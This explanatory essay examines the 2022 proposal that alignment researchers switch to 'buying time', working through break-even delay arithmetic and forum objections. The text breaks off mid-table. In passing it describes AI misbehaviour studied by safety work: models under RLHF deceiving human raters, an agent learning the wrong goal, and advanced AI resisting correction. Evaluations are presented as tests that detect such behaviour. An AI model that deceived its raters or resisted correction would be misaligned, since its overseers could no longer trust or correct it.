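# The 2022 argument that alignment researchers should switch to buying time

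## What did the 2022 proposal ask alignment researchers to do?

In November 2022 Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen proposed that about half of the people researching AI alignment should work on delaying dangerous AI, so that the rest would have longer to make it safe. They made the case in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), posted on 5 November on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart in the effective altruism movement. On 12 November they followed it with *Ways to buy time* (2022), a list of projects. Both posts appeared shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, when AI companies and worries about them were not yet everyday news.

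Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behavior line by line. They adjust billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well on some measure, which only approximates what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that people rate highly. The model may learn to give true answers or answers that merely look good to the rater, and developers cannot tell which from the ratings alone. This is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot. Alignment researchers worry about the same problem in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, because such a capable system with the wrong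 goal might resist correction and could, in the worst case, cause human extinction.

Few people worked on the problem. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 that September, with another 100 people in non-technical safety work. Earlier estimates were around 100 researchers in total. McAleese also found that the number of technical researchers had been growing exponentially and could reach 1,000 by the end of the decade. The figure of 300 was in common use by November. Linch, for example, cited it in a comment on the EA Forum copy of the first post, alongside a guess that 30,000 people were working on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful but not necessarily safer.

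### The claim and its percentages

The proposal's most modest claim was that more alignment researchers should do time-buying work "instead of technical alignment research (or whatever else they were doing)." This was a claim about the margin, so someone could accept it and think that only a dozen people should switch.

Wasil, Jimenez and Larsen estimated that 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on solving alignment. They wanted 50% to do so and the other 50% to do time-buying work, meaning work whose main purpose is to delay dangerous AI. They set a second target for community-builders, the people who run the courses, student groups and fellowships that bring newcomers into the field. They thought about 90% of the competent ones were doing ordinary recruitment of future alignment researchers, and they wanted 70% to do that and 30% to buy time. The summary of their post gave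 both targets as ranges, with 40–60% of alignment researchers and 20–40% of community-builders doing time-buying work.

The 50% is the share of researchers the three wanted on time-buying work in the end, not the share who should quit their research, since some people were already doing something other than direct alignment research. Applied to McAleese's 300 technical researchers, the percentages mean that 240 people were working directly on alignment and the three wanted 150, so about 90 would leave, which is still a very large change for a small field. The three considered the worry that too many people might follow their advice, but thought this was unlikely because the community leaned so heavily toward technical work.

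They also wanted the community to regard time-buying work as a career path comparable to technical research, or better, and funders to back more of it. They wanted strategists to think concretely about how this work could go wrong, including whether it would ever make sense to speed up capabilities research, for instance if OpenAI were about to lose its lead to a lab that cared less about safety.

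The post gave four reasons to prefer delay to research. First, a delay helps every alignment researcher at once, so one person who achieves it multiplies the effort of the whole field. Second, some time-buying work adds "end time," extra time just before AGI arrives, when the field is at its largest and has near-AGI systems to study. Third, a few people produce most of the value in alignment research, so many of the others would do more good by buying time for those few than by doing their own research. Fourth, much time-buying work has other benefits, such as new recruits to alignment research and better relations between companies.

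*Ways to buy time* sets out some of the assumptions behind all four reasons. The first is that AGI will arrive in roughly 5 to 15 years. The second is that alignment is hard and unlikely to come about by default, and that current approaches will probably fail. The third is that earlier efforts at each kind of time-buying work left room for more targeted and ambitious ones. The second assumption matters most, because if existing methods were going to be good enough, the field would not be short of time and a year's delay would help little. The argument would also be weaker for a reader who expected AGI in fifty years, since a few more months would add little to the wait.

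### How the delay would come about

The authors wanted to change the choices of the labs closest to building AGI, which they called "ODA+" (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a small number of others). They did not plan to stop anyone from building AGI.

The proposal assumed that timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AGI is built, depend largely on the culture of the major labs. *Ways to buy time* broke this down into how worried a lab's leaders and researchers are about catastrophe, whether they have concrete measures available to reduce the risk, and how burdensome those measures are. This is why the list of projects includes both persuasion and tool-building. A worried researcher with nothing specific to do will probably carry on as before, and a lab that sees no danger won't use a safety test even if it's a good one.

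If a lab took the risk seriously and had a practical measure available, the authors expected it to change its behavior in four ways that would delay AGI. It would do less capabilities research, or move some of its people to safety work. It would publish less, so that rivals could not build on its discoveries. It would coordinate more with other labs, which would ease race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals might get there first. And it would hold back models that it would otherwise have deployed. Alignment researchers would use the extra time.

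They illustrated the last of these changes with an imaginary lab called Magma. Before deploying a new model, Magma contacts the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Beth Barnes led a project to develop evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. ARC tests the model and finds, for example, that it deceives people in certain contexts, or that it has learned goals that differ from the intended ones in situations unlike its training. Magma postpones the release and works with ARC and others to fix the model.

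The story is plausible, but it describes a delay to one company's release of one model, not a delay to AGI. Magma could go on training a successor privately, and its competitors have received no bad news about their own models. An alignment researcher replying to the second post said that when one lab withheld its latest model, somebody else soon released an equally good one openly. For AGI itself to come later, enough of the leading labs have to change course at about the same time, or one lab has to be so far ahead that its caution alone delays AGI.

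### Seven kinds of work

*Ways to buy time* sorts the projects into seven kinds. Four of them aim to change minds inside the labs.

The most straightforward way to buy time was direct outreach to people building AGI. Some of them had never heard the core arguments for the risk, and the authors thought that reading these arguments would make a portion of them more concerned. Others knew the arguments but had specific reasons for doubting them, so they needed to talk with someone who knew both alignment and machine learning well, for example in a series of one-to-one meetings between alignment researchers and lab researchers. Non-technical people could help by arranging the meetings and handling the logistics, which partly answers a commenter who had asked how a community-builder was supposed to buy time.

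A second kind of work was writing new material that made the arguments concrete. Much of the existing literature was philosophical, and much of it predated large language models, while engineers often wanted evidence from real systems. The proposal cited *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin always sat at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and the two behaviors were indistinguishable during training.

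A related kind of work is demonstrating dangerous abilities and alignment failures in existing models. Barnes's evaluations are one example. Another is a video game that Encultured, a company led by Andrew Critch, was developing so that a lab could release its system into the game and watch for deception or attempts to gain power. The authors also suggested new experiments, including a thorough study of whether deceiving the human rater earns a model a higher reward under RLHF.

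The fourth kind is to "break" alignment proposals by finding their flaws and arguing the case well. Many lab researchers accepted that alignment was a problem but believed that some existing method would solve it. The obvious target was RLHF, which critics said favors models that deceive the people giving the feedback. The authors complained that such criticisms stayed in office conversations and LessWrong posts and did not reach the people at labs whose plans depended on RLHF.

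Alignment researchers could also organize coordination events that bring them together with AGI researchers, as Anthropic had done with a retreat on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They could support or join the safety and governance teams at the labs, such as DeepMind's safety team. These teams are responsible for pressing a company to tighten its security, invest in alignment and keep some results unpublished. Finally, a lab can adopt a safety standard in the hope that others copy it. Examples include a clause in OpenAI's charter under which OpenAI would stop competing with another project that came close to building AGI and would assist it instead.

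They rated some of the seven more highly than others, and they considered the importance of each kind of work separately from the number of people it could use. They thought one or two very capable teams could organize all the coordination events worth holding, while five or more teams could usefully work on demonstrating alignment failures. They also thought that projects with little potential for harm were the best place to put large numbers of people.

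| Kind of work | Technical? | In the top three for importance | In the top three for absorbing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct outreach to AGI researchers | Partly | Yes | No |
| New, more concrete resources | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demonstrations of alignment failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking alignment proposals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coordination events | Partly | Yes | No |
| Supporting safety and governance teams at labs | No | No | No |
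| Safety standards for labs | No | No | No |

Only demonstrations appear on both lists. All three kinds of work with room for many people are technical. A researcher who took the advice would quite likely keep running experiments on models and writing up the results, but for engineers at OpenAI or DeepMind who do not yet see the problem. For most of the people it addressed, the proposal therefore meant a smaller change than leaving research for diplomacy, even though it sounds like a call to do that.

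The authors warned that many of the projects could do serious harm and had a chance of working only if the people doing them could notice when their efforts were speeding up AGI or clouding their own judgment. They referred readers to a long comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, on how such work could backfire, and said they agreed with many of its concerns. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more pessimistic about the list. He thought roughly half of the projects would do net harm if people did them badly. He liked the other half, but thought the way to do them was to get hired by a safety or governance team at a lab, since those teams were already working on them and knew which standards were feasible.

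### Is "buying time" one kind of work?

Several readers who liked the individual projects disliked the label "buying time." David Johnston asked under the first post why the authors did not simply call it "persuading AI researchers," since that was the direct aim and delay was only one possible result. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the label combined three kinds of work. In the commenter's view, evaluations are mostly a branch of technical alignment research, because good ones draw on the same skills as other work on understanding models. Coordination between labs is governance work, which people should do in close consultation with those already inside the labs. The third kind is outreach, and outreach that buys time looks much like outreach that recruits alignment researchers. A label that covers all three does little to help someone choose a career.

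The category is so broad that the target percentages are also hard to interpret. Another LessWrong commenter estimated that close to 50% of the alignment community was already buying time by the authors' definition. People on safety teams at labs can persuade decision-makers not to deploy an unsafe system, and researchers who build safety benchmarks or document failures are producing the demonstrations the authors asked for. On the EA Forum, Spencer Becker-Kahn similarly reported always having seen technical safety work on present-day methods as a way of buying time. If they are right, the field had roughly met the target before anyone proposed it. The authors' figure of 80% would then reflect what researchers thought they were doing, and much of the proposed shift would be a change of emphasis within existing jobs.

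Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, made a less friendly version of the complaint. He thought the post read like AI governance and AI strategy reinvented under another name, with little effort to learn what people in those fields already thought. He had in mind questions such as how to let all the labs slow down at a critical stage, or whether warning powerful actors about AI mainly makes them put more into the race. A commenter replied that newcomers need not study the field before contributing, because it was so confused and so much of its literature was advocacy in disguise. The list's omissions give Kulveit's point some support. A commenter called Mau observed that nearly all the examples were technical research or outreach to technical researchers, and that hardly any involved governments, although the United States government had obvious power over the labs on its soil. The second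 post, a week later, did not fill that gap.

Thomas Woodside, who comments on LessWrong as TW123, objected to the purpose implied by the label "buying time". He agreed that longer timelines would be good, other things being equal, and he wanted more coordination between labs. But the post treated these mainly as ways to give alignment researchers more time to solve the problem, and he doubted there would ever be a point at which it was solved because, short of a mathematical proof that an AI system is beneficial, there is always more to do to make it reliable. One reply proposed defining "solved" as a less than 10% chance that AI kills more than a billion people within five years of AGI. Woodside accepted the definition but found it odd to call that solving a problem.

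His larger point was that the people who post on LessWrong are few and have little money, while a government or a company like DeepMind or OpenAI could invest far more in safety than it did. Coordination might also determine whether labs adopt any alignment proposals at all. Woodside therefore argued that when a lab comes to care about safety, its own spending and its willingness to use safety methods should count as a main benefit, rather than a side benefit as in the post. He preferred to call such work "improving contributing factors," a phrase that he and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had used for similar projects.

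The choice of measure affects which work counts as useful. Outreach might persuade a lab to monitor its models closely, using a method it would otherwise have ignored, without changing the date AGI arrives. That outreach would achieve nothing if measured by delay, but it may be extremely useful by Woodside's measure.

The authors partly conceded this in *Ways to buy time*. Its table lists other possible benefits of each kind of work, including more trust between labs and a lower chance that a lab deploys a dangerous system, and they acknowledged in a disclaimer that many of these benefits are large. They still thought the main benefit of most of the projects was the effect on time, but said they would not present their arguments for that view there. The omission matters because their first reason for switching, the multiplier, applies only to delay. A month's delay is worth more when there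 are more alignment researchers to use it. The value of a lab's decision to adopt a monitoring method depends instead on how well the method works, which is a question for technical research.

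## When does an hour spent on delay beat an hour of research?

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez give four reasons for buying time. Only the multiplier, their point that a delay helps every alignment researcher at once, can be reduced to arithmetic. Emrik, who commented on both forums, turned it into a formula.

Suppose that N people research alignment, all equally productive, and call what one of them produces in a year one unit. A researcher who spends this year on alignment adds one unit. If the same person spends the year on time-buying work and pushes AGI back by d years, the whole field gets d more years and produces N × d more units. Delay is the better use of the year when N × d is greater than 1, or

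d > 1/N.

If N is the 300 technical researchers that McAleese counted in 2022, 1/N of a year is about 1.2 days. This is the break-even delay, which is how long a person must delay AGI to make up for a year of their own lost research. Someone who spends a year on outreach and delays AGI by two days adds more alignment research than they would have by doing research that year.

The break-even delay per person-year falls as the field grows. McAleese's range for 2022 was 99 to 558 researchers, which gives a break-even delay from 3.7 days down to 16 hours. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found about 600 people in technical safety work, so by then a person-year had to buy only about 15 hours of delay.

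These amounts are tiny, which makes the argument look very strong but also makes it almost impossible to check. Nobody could detect a delay of 1.2 days in a process that takes ten years, so people doing time-buying work would never learn from the date of AGI whether they had beaten the threshold. Also, d is an average over good and bad outcomes, so a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by four months is enough to cancel a gain of 1.2 days.

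*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a rough idea of how much developers would have to change. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, developers put half of their computing power into capabilities research and the period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, cutting that share from 50% to 49% extends the period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. So a person who spent a year persuading all the leading developers to make this cut, and succeeded, would gain more than twice the 1.2-day threshold.

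In the model, even halving the computing power for capabilities research lengthens the 18 months to only 22.1. One reason is that the total supply of computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it at each later stage. The other is that doubling the computing power speeds up research by only about 40%. Gan chose these values to describe a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

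### Do the people building AI cancel out?

In an objection to Akash Wasil's EA Forum post, Linch put the number of alignment researchers at 300 and capabilities researchers at 30,000. On those numbers, buying time is on average 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so a person would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research for the switch to be worthwhile. Linch also intuitively agreed with the post, and asked how to reconcile that intuition with the objection.

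Emrik replied that the number of people building AI cancels out of the comparison. They determine when AGI arrives, but that deadline is the same for someone who does research and someone who tries to postpone it. The comparison depends on how much alignment work gets done before the deadline. If 300 researchers get one more day, they do 300 researcher-days of work, whether 3,000 or 30,000 people are building AI.

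Linch answered that the number still affects how hard it is to gain the day of delay. Labs would gladly adopt an alignment method that was as easy to install as a free software package. But delaying AGI goes against their interests, and Linch expected the effort of persuading them to depend on how many people had a stake in AGI.

Emrik is right about how much a day of delay is worth, but gaining one takes as much work as Linch says. Suppose, for illustration, that the 30,000 are all equally productive and that AGI is ten years away. Persuading one of them to stop working for a year removes one 30,000th of that year's progress and delays AGI by about 18 minutes. Reaching the break-even delay of 1.2 days would take 100 such people, the same ratio Linch gives. If each of them quits for good, AI development loses ten years of work per person, so ten resignations a year would be enough, though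 that is still a lot to bring about.

This kind of one-by-one persuasion would also achieve much more if it recruited people into alignment research than if it only got them to quit. In the same illustration, a capabilities researcher who quits for good delays AGI by about three hours, which gives the 300 alignment researchers a tenth of a person-year in total. If the person moves into alignment research instead, the field gains ten person-years. In an earlier post, Peter S. Park had similarly urged the community to recruit talented capabilities researchers into safety.

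Most of the projects in the 2022 proposal did not depend on resignations, however. If a lab's leaders hold back a model because of an evaluation, one decision changes the work of hundreds of people. The effort required then depends much less on the number of engineers than on how many decision-makers someone has to convince and how much they stand to lose. Emrik replied to Linch with the related point that in a larger AI industry, a good argument can reach more people, and governance that affects all of them achieves more.

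The factor of 100 is too pessimistic as a general estimate, but it is a reasonable caution about outreach to individual engineers. The total of 30,000 is very uncertain. Max Clarke guessed that only about 3,000 people were really pushing AI forward, and that perhaps 30 were doing the same for alignment. McAleese cited Benjamin Todd's figure of more than 100,000 capabilities researchers, but thought it far too high because it included people who do not advance the state of the art. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers may also be rising. A commenter on the 2025 update estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year, while McAleese put the growth of technical safety at 21%.

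### From one researcher to ninety

One person can use the formula to decide whether to switch, but it doesn't show that half the field should, because the value of a delay depends on how many researchers are left to use the extra time.

As an illustration, take a field of 300 people with ten years until AGI, in which 240 people work directly on alignment. They will do 2,400 person-years of research. If 90 of them move to time-buying work, as the proposal's percentages imply, 150 remain. To get the same amount of research done, the field needs an extra delay of D years, where

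150 × (10 + D) = 2,400.

If everyone is equally productive, the break-even delay is D = 6 years. The 90 people spend 900 person-years on time-buying work before the original date, so each person-year has to produce an average of 2.4 days of delay, twice the 1.2-day figure. In general, the average break-even delay per person-year is one year divided by the number of researchers who stay.

The break-even delay for Larsen and colleagues' 50% target is six years, which is a lot to add to a wait of ten. It is about as large as the best outcome they described for one of their favorite projects. They thought that in an ideal world an evaluation could be so compelling that several labs slowed down, potentially delaying AGI by "multiple years." Their post made its claim "on the margin" but also recommended the 50% share, which the arithmetic for the marginal claim does not support.

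Later writers have made a similar distinction. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a large effort to slow AI down, but rejects the view that the safety community should more or less give up on technical work and devote itself to restraint, because learning how to make AI systems safe remains worth a serious effort even if alignment is hard. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* criticizes people who avoid doing or publishing alignment work for fear of speeding up AI, and argues that the small slowdown they gain does not come close to making up for what is lost. This applies the break-even comparison to a different choice, whether to hold back alignment work, and the comparison favors research over delay when many researchers hold back and AI development hardly slows.

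### What the formula leaves out

The six years would be a poor forecast because the example holds fixed several things that change in practice. The table varies one or two of them at a time. Every row is an illustration in which 90 of 240 researchers switch to buying time and AGI is initially ten years away.

| Assumption | Delay needed to make up the lost research |
|---|---|
| Equal researchers, constant field size | 6 years |
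| The 90 return to research when the extra time begins | 3.75 years |
| Research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers | 2.6 years |
| Half of what the 90 do also counts as research | 2.3 years |
| The field grows by 28% a year, and the same share does time-buying work throughout | 1.8 years |
| As above, but growth slows in proportion to the loss of researchers | 5.6 years |

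The square-root row describes diminishing returns. If many researchers are working on the same few problems, losing some of them reduces progress by less than their share of the headcount. Emrik suspected that returns were already falling steeply, since people take the easiest problems first and larger groups are harder to coordinate. McAleese found no such effect in the number of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. In a model fitted to the forum's authors, doubling the number of contributors doubles the output. McAleese added that more posts would mean faster progress only if researchers could split large problems into parts and work on them separately. The post count is therefore weak evidence of how much progress the field would lose if some researchers left.

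Time-buying work also has diminishing returns. The table does not show them because it covers the delay people need to achieve, and diminishing returns reduce the delay they actually achieve. The first person to organize a meeting between labs can invite the most receptive researchers, but the ninetieth has to find something the other 89 have not tried. In the comments on *Ways to buy time*, Rohin Shah summarized his main objection as "you can't usefully throw hundreds of people at this," although he accepted that a few people could do much of it well. A proposal to move 90 people depends on their average result, which will be lower than the result of the best few.

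Delay looks better when the field is growing. McAleese estimated in 2022 that the number of technical researchers had been growing by 28% a year. At that rate, a field of 300 would grow to about 3,500 in ten years, and one extra day at the end would add more than nine person-years of research. This is one reason why time just before AGI may be especially valuable.

But the field's growth may depend on the researchers who leave. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on how to plan for different dates of AGI, points out that researchers can mentor new researchers and that past insights can guide later work. If the people who leave would have trained new researchers, the field loses those researchers too. The last row shows the extreme case, where recruitment depends entirely on the people who stay and nearly all the benefit of growth disappears. The truth is probably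 between the last two rows, because outreach to AI researchers also brings some of them into alignment.

Emrik raised a related objection, that alignment research may be worth more now than later because useful ideas take time to spread. Few people bother to learn an idea at first, but each person who does gives others more reason to learn it, so adoption speeds up until most of the field has the idea. An idea found early makes more people more efficient for longer.

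If researchers are equally productive, compounding does not change how long a delay is needed to make up for a year of research lost today. Suppose that a year of work today leads to three units of research by the time AGI arrives, because everyone builds on it. By then the accumulated ideas will have made each researcher three times as productive, so each extra day also produces three times as much research. Losing one average researcher for a year sets a field of N researchers back by 1/N of a year, and a delay of the same length lets it catch up.

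The objection is much stronger when the person who leaves would have had better ideas than most, and it is also stronger if people need the knowledge before AGI arrives. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats safety knowledge as a stock that makes every later model less dangerous. Waiting for better models to study may make research more productive, but the models built in the meantime go without its protection. If one of them causes a catastrophe, extra time at the end comes too late. Emrik noted that outreach can compound in the same way as research, and became only a little more skeptical of time-buying. In a later edit to another comment, Emrik reported being substantially less optimistic about time-buying, but still considered it a high priority to investigate.

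Unlike research, delay also exposes people to existing AI systems for longer. In Gan's main scenario, each extra month of safety research removes about 8% of the danger still to come but adds another month of exposure to current models. On balance, one more month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the danger came only from having models in use, at a constant level, and not from the step to more powerful ones, the extra months would increase the risk. Gan adds in a companion paper that nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the danger. Low productivity would reduce the value of both research and delay, so it would not change the comparison between them in the basic formula, but it would make the extra exposure harder to justify.

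The half-research row in the table may be the most realistic for the people the proposal addressed. Demonstrating that a model learns the wrong goal produces both a result that other alignment researchers can use and evidence to show to a lab. If half of that year's value counts as research, only half a unit is lost, and the marginal break-even delay drops from 1.2 days to about 15 hours. Research also helps to buy time, since a field that cut it too far would eventually have less to demonstrate. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the best past efforts to buy time owed a lot to ideas from technical alignment research, and Emrik expected each kind of work to help the other.

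### The authors' own estimate

In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues reported their own calculation that an hour an alignment researcher spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 "quality-adjusted research hours" in expectation. They called several of their assumptions conservative. For example, the calculation left out their belief that people differ more in how much they achieve in alignment research than in time-buying work.

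They said they were revising the calculation and hoped to post it. It is not in *Ways to buy time*, and they do not appear to have published it since. Readers cannot see how much delay they expected from an hour of work, how many researchers they thought would benefit, or whether they subtracted anything for efforts that backfire. They also did not explain the quality adjustment. If they gave extra weight to hours just before AGI, a shorter delay would produce the same figure.

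The range can still be compared with the example by ignoring the adjustment and assuming a field of 300 equal researchers. At 1.5 to 5 hours per hour, a person-year then buys 1.8 to 6.1 days, which is more than the marginal break-even delay of 1.2 days. Ninety people working for ten years at those rates would delay AGI by 4.5 to 15 years, and in the simplest case they need 6. The low end of the authors' estimate therefore supports moving one more researcher but not 90, unless the field is growing or much of the time-buying work is also research. The high end supports both, but only if the ninetieth person buys as much time as the first.

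## Who should switch, and what would technical research lose?

The break-even delay of six years comes from an example in which 240 researchers are equally productive. But Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Alignment research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value. They expected time-buying work to be less heavy-tailed, and their advice on who should switch depends on this difference. Technical research loses little when someone who is unlikely to become a top researcher leaves.

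This is an argument from comparative advantage, the idea that people should choose their work by what they would give up to do it. An outstanding researcher who is also the best in the field at explaining the risks to a lab's leaders might still do more good by staying in research, while an average researcher who is only average at outreach might do more good by switching.

The authors illustrated the idea with a graph of impact by percentile, with one curve for technical alignment research and another for time-buying work. The research curve is more heavy-tailed, so its impact is concentrated among people at the highest percentiles. They based the graph on their beliefs rather than data, called it a rough approximation, and noted that both curves should dip below zero because both kinds of work can do net harm. Habryka replied with a rival graph and guessed that people around the 70th percentile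 should work harder on buying time.

The advice holds only if time-buying is worth more than research for most people and research is worth more for the top researchers. Even then, individuals can't decide from the graph alone, because the choice depends on their ability in both research and outreach. Someone at the 60th percentile in research could be at the 20th or the 95th in outreach.

### How uneven talent changes the six years

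Suppose that 24 of the 240 researchers each produce 50 units of research a year and the other 216 each produce one. The 24 would then produce 1,200 of the 1,416 total units, so the top tenth of the field would do about 85% of the research.

Over ten years, the whole field would produce 14,160 units. If 90 ordinary researchers leave to buy time, the people who stay produce 1,326 units a year, and the break-even delay D comes from

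1,326 × (10 + D) = 14,160.

D is about 0.68 years, or eight months, which is much easier to achieve than six years. The 90 people spend 900 person-years on time-buying work, so each person-year would need to produce less than seven hours of delay.

The result changes quickly if a few of the wrong people leave.

| Who the 90 are | Research lost per year | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary researchers | 90 units | 8 months |
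| 87 ordinary and 3 top researchers | 237 units | 2 years |
| 81 ordinary and 9 top researchers | 531 units | 6 years |

The last row shows the expected result if people leave at random, since a tenth of the field are top researchers. It gives the same six years as the example with equal researchers. A heavy tail therefore doesn't help the proposal by itself, and the whole saving comes from choosing the right people to leave.

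Who switches matters more when the gap between top researchers and the others is larger. If top researchers are worth 100 times as much as the others, a delay of about four months makes up for losing 90 ordinary researchers, but if 3 of the 90 are top researchers, the delay needed rises to 21 months.

The example also assumes that top researchers work just as well after the others have gone, but some of them depend on colleagues to write code, run experiments and find mistakes. If the 90 who leave are all ordinary researchers, and their departure makes each of the 24 top researchers 10% less productive, the break-even delay rises from 8 months to about 21. The figure of 50 to 100 may also be partly due to the help the best people get, in which case the people who help them are worth more than their own papers suggest.

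### Can anyone tell who the best researchers will be?

Larsen and colleagues thought that after someone had spent 6 to 12 months trying to solve alignment, it was often easy to tell whether they had a reasonable chance of being among the best at it. They wanted anyone "somewhat likely" to be among the best to stay in research, and others to buy time. They were most eager to move people who had been pushed into technical work and still had no promising ideas after years of trying, or who had strong evidence that they were worse at it than their peers.

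They also admitted that among the top 10% of junior researchers it was extremely hard to tell who would end up in the tail, but they thought it relatively easy to tell who was in the top 10–20%. A field that can do this can keep its entire top fifth, which in the example means keeping 48 people and choosing the 90 who switch from the remaining 192. If the sorting is accurate, none of the top 24 researchers leave, even though nobody knows which of the 48 they are.

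The argument is weakest in assuming that the sorting is that accurate. The authors gave no evidence for this, and in the same passage they said that feedback in alignment research was poor. Someone with a new theory of how an advanced AI system forms goals may wait years to find out whether it is right, and senior researchers often disagree about which theories are worth pursuing. In the example, misjudging and losing 3 of the 24 top researchers, or one in eight, triples the break-even delay, though that error rate would be good for almost any hiring process.

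Sending away a top researcher, which loses 50 units a year, is also a much worse mistake than wasting some of an ordinary researcher's time by keeping them when they should have switched. Someone with a 2% chance of being a top researcher is worth about two units a year in expectation, twice as much as someone with no chance. The authors' rule of keeping anyone who is somewhat likely to be at the top is therefore sensible, but it leaves fewer people to move. Researchers who are merely discouraged are risky to move, because self-doubt is weak evidence of a lack of ability.

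Newcomers are the hardest to assess and the easiest to persuade to switch. Many of the people who will be top researchers in ten years are newcomers now. If newcomers leave before anyone can assess them, the field loses future top researchers in proportion to the number who leave, and the six-year row of the table applies.

The pipeline also needs ordinary researchers with some experience. By 2026 the field had many programs for new researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, so organizations looked for junior staff who could work almost alone. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Someone with four years of unremarkable papers, who might have looked like an obvious candidate to leave technical research in 2022, could now be supervising five others.

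Many beginners could switch with little loss to technical research. Technical safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. If a beginner turns down one of these places to work on policy instead, the field loses only the difference between their work and the next applicant's, which may be small. The simple formula overstates this loss because it leaves out the replacement's work. The loss is even smaller if the beginner can't find a research job.

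### Would the people who leave be good at buying time?

The authors listed skills they thought were especially useful for each kind of work. For alignment research, they wanted abstract thinking, the ability to come up with new ideas and make them precise, and a tolerance for little guidance and long periods of confusion. For time-buying, they wanted people who could strengthen existing ideas, design experiments, respond to feedback, understand how capabilities researchers think, and communicate well. Both required good knowledge of machine learning and the arguments about AI risk.

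Their standard example of a median researcher was a scholar at SERI MATS (now MATS), which pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. According to his MATS profile, Larsen was in the summer 2022 cohort of 31 scholars, who spent five weeks online and eight weeks in Berkeley. The authors thought many median scholars could write something like the paper on goal misgeneralization, explain the alignment problem more clearly or organize good outreach. They did not expect these scholars to create their own research agendas or make major conceptual advances.

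A commenter on LessWrong objected that the list of time-buying skills reads like a description of a good empirical researcher. The commenter argued that it would be bad for alignment if the people best at experiments stopped doing alignment research, since even someone who thinks present experiments are useless will eventually need skilled people to turn theorists' ideas into working systems. The objection is strong because the authors' two lists mostly separate theorists from experimenters, while their argument depends on separating top researchers from ordinary ones. Losing an excellent experimenter who is poor at abstract theory would hurt research, but the lists make that person a natural candidate to leave.

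Technical research loses less when researchers switch to demonstrating alignment failures than when they switch to outreach and coordination. Much of the work on demonstrations is also research, while outreach and coordination use an experimenter's communication skills but not their experimental skills.

The same commenter expected buying time to be hard because it means getting many companies to stop doing something they have strong incentives to do. Doubling the alignment field seemed easier to the commenter because the field was so small. On this view, a good communicator who leaves technical research should perhaps recruit researchers instead of asking labs to slow down.

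Emrik doubted that time-buying is less heavy-tailed than research. Much of it depends on social influence, which follows a power law because people who are already well known attract more attention. One well-connected person may persuade a lab's chief executive, while fifty others never get a meeting. Emrik still thought top alignment researchers should mostly stay in research, since the traits that make someone a top researcher only partly overlap with those that make someone influential.

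If Emrik is right, the argument about the best researchers still holds, but the case for moving the median researcher is much weaker. Most of the 90 would have little influence, and the delay would depend on a few of them. Larsen and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expected time-buying to have a lighter tail overall, but allowed that building good evaluations and demonstrations could be more heavy-tailed than running interpretability experiments. They also wanted many people to work on demonstrations, so this concession affects a large part of their plan.

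Jan Kulveit argued that anyone the post persuaded to leave technical work was probably a poor fit for ambitious time-buying. He reasoned that a promising strategist who had spent a long time in AI safety would have realized before late 2022 that strategy and governance matter. He most wanted people who understood both the technical and strategic problems, and he feared an influx of people who understood neither.

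This warning is fair for diplomacy between labs, where an inexperienced person can do damage and a good strategist would probably have become interested earlier. It is less convincing for technical demonstrations, because a capable experimenter may never have considered making them. The test would also have excluded the three authors, who wrote that they had been steering people toward the core technical problems only a few months before.

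In their post, the three had tried to limit the danger by asking for outreach only from people who understood the technical arguments, had good social skills and judgment, and could consult experienced advisers. Those requirements rule out some of the people they wanted to switch to buying time. Another commenter thought the post encouraged a broad audience to work on buying time without helping to identify who should, and that the wrong people could easily switch as a result.

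### Is avoiding the hard problem a mistake?

The authors also answered the objection that problems get solved by people who try to solve them, not by people who avoid them and hope somebody else will succeed later. They replied that winning over mainstream machine learning researchers is itself one of the hardest problems in the field. They added that a delay helps people already working on the core of alignment, and that anyone with a promising approach to it should carry on.

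The last two replies work if the field has enough people with promising approaches, because extra time is worth little if nobody uses it well. Larsen later came close to making this objection about the field at that time. As a donor on Manifund, a website where people fund projects directly, Larsen gave $40,000 to an independent alignment researcher because few people were thinking seriously about how to solve alignment. Larsen expected that the work would probably not matter in the end, but considered it cheap and neglected, with a large payoff if it succeeded. The grant is compatible with the 2022 argument, which always reserved research for people who might be at the top of the field. It also suggests that Larsen by then saw fewer serious attempts at the core problem than the size of the field implied.

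### Did technical research shrink?

The authors thought it unlikely that too many people would follow their advice, and they were right. McAleese's two counts, made three years apart, show that technical research grew quickly. Both are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one person.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
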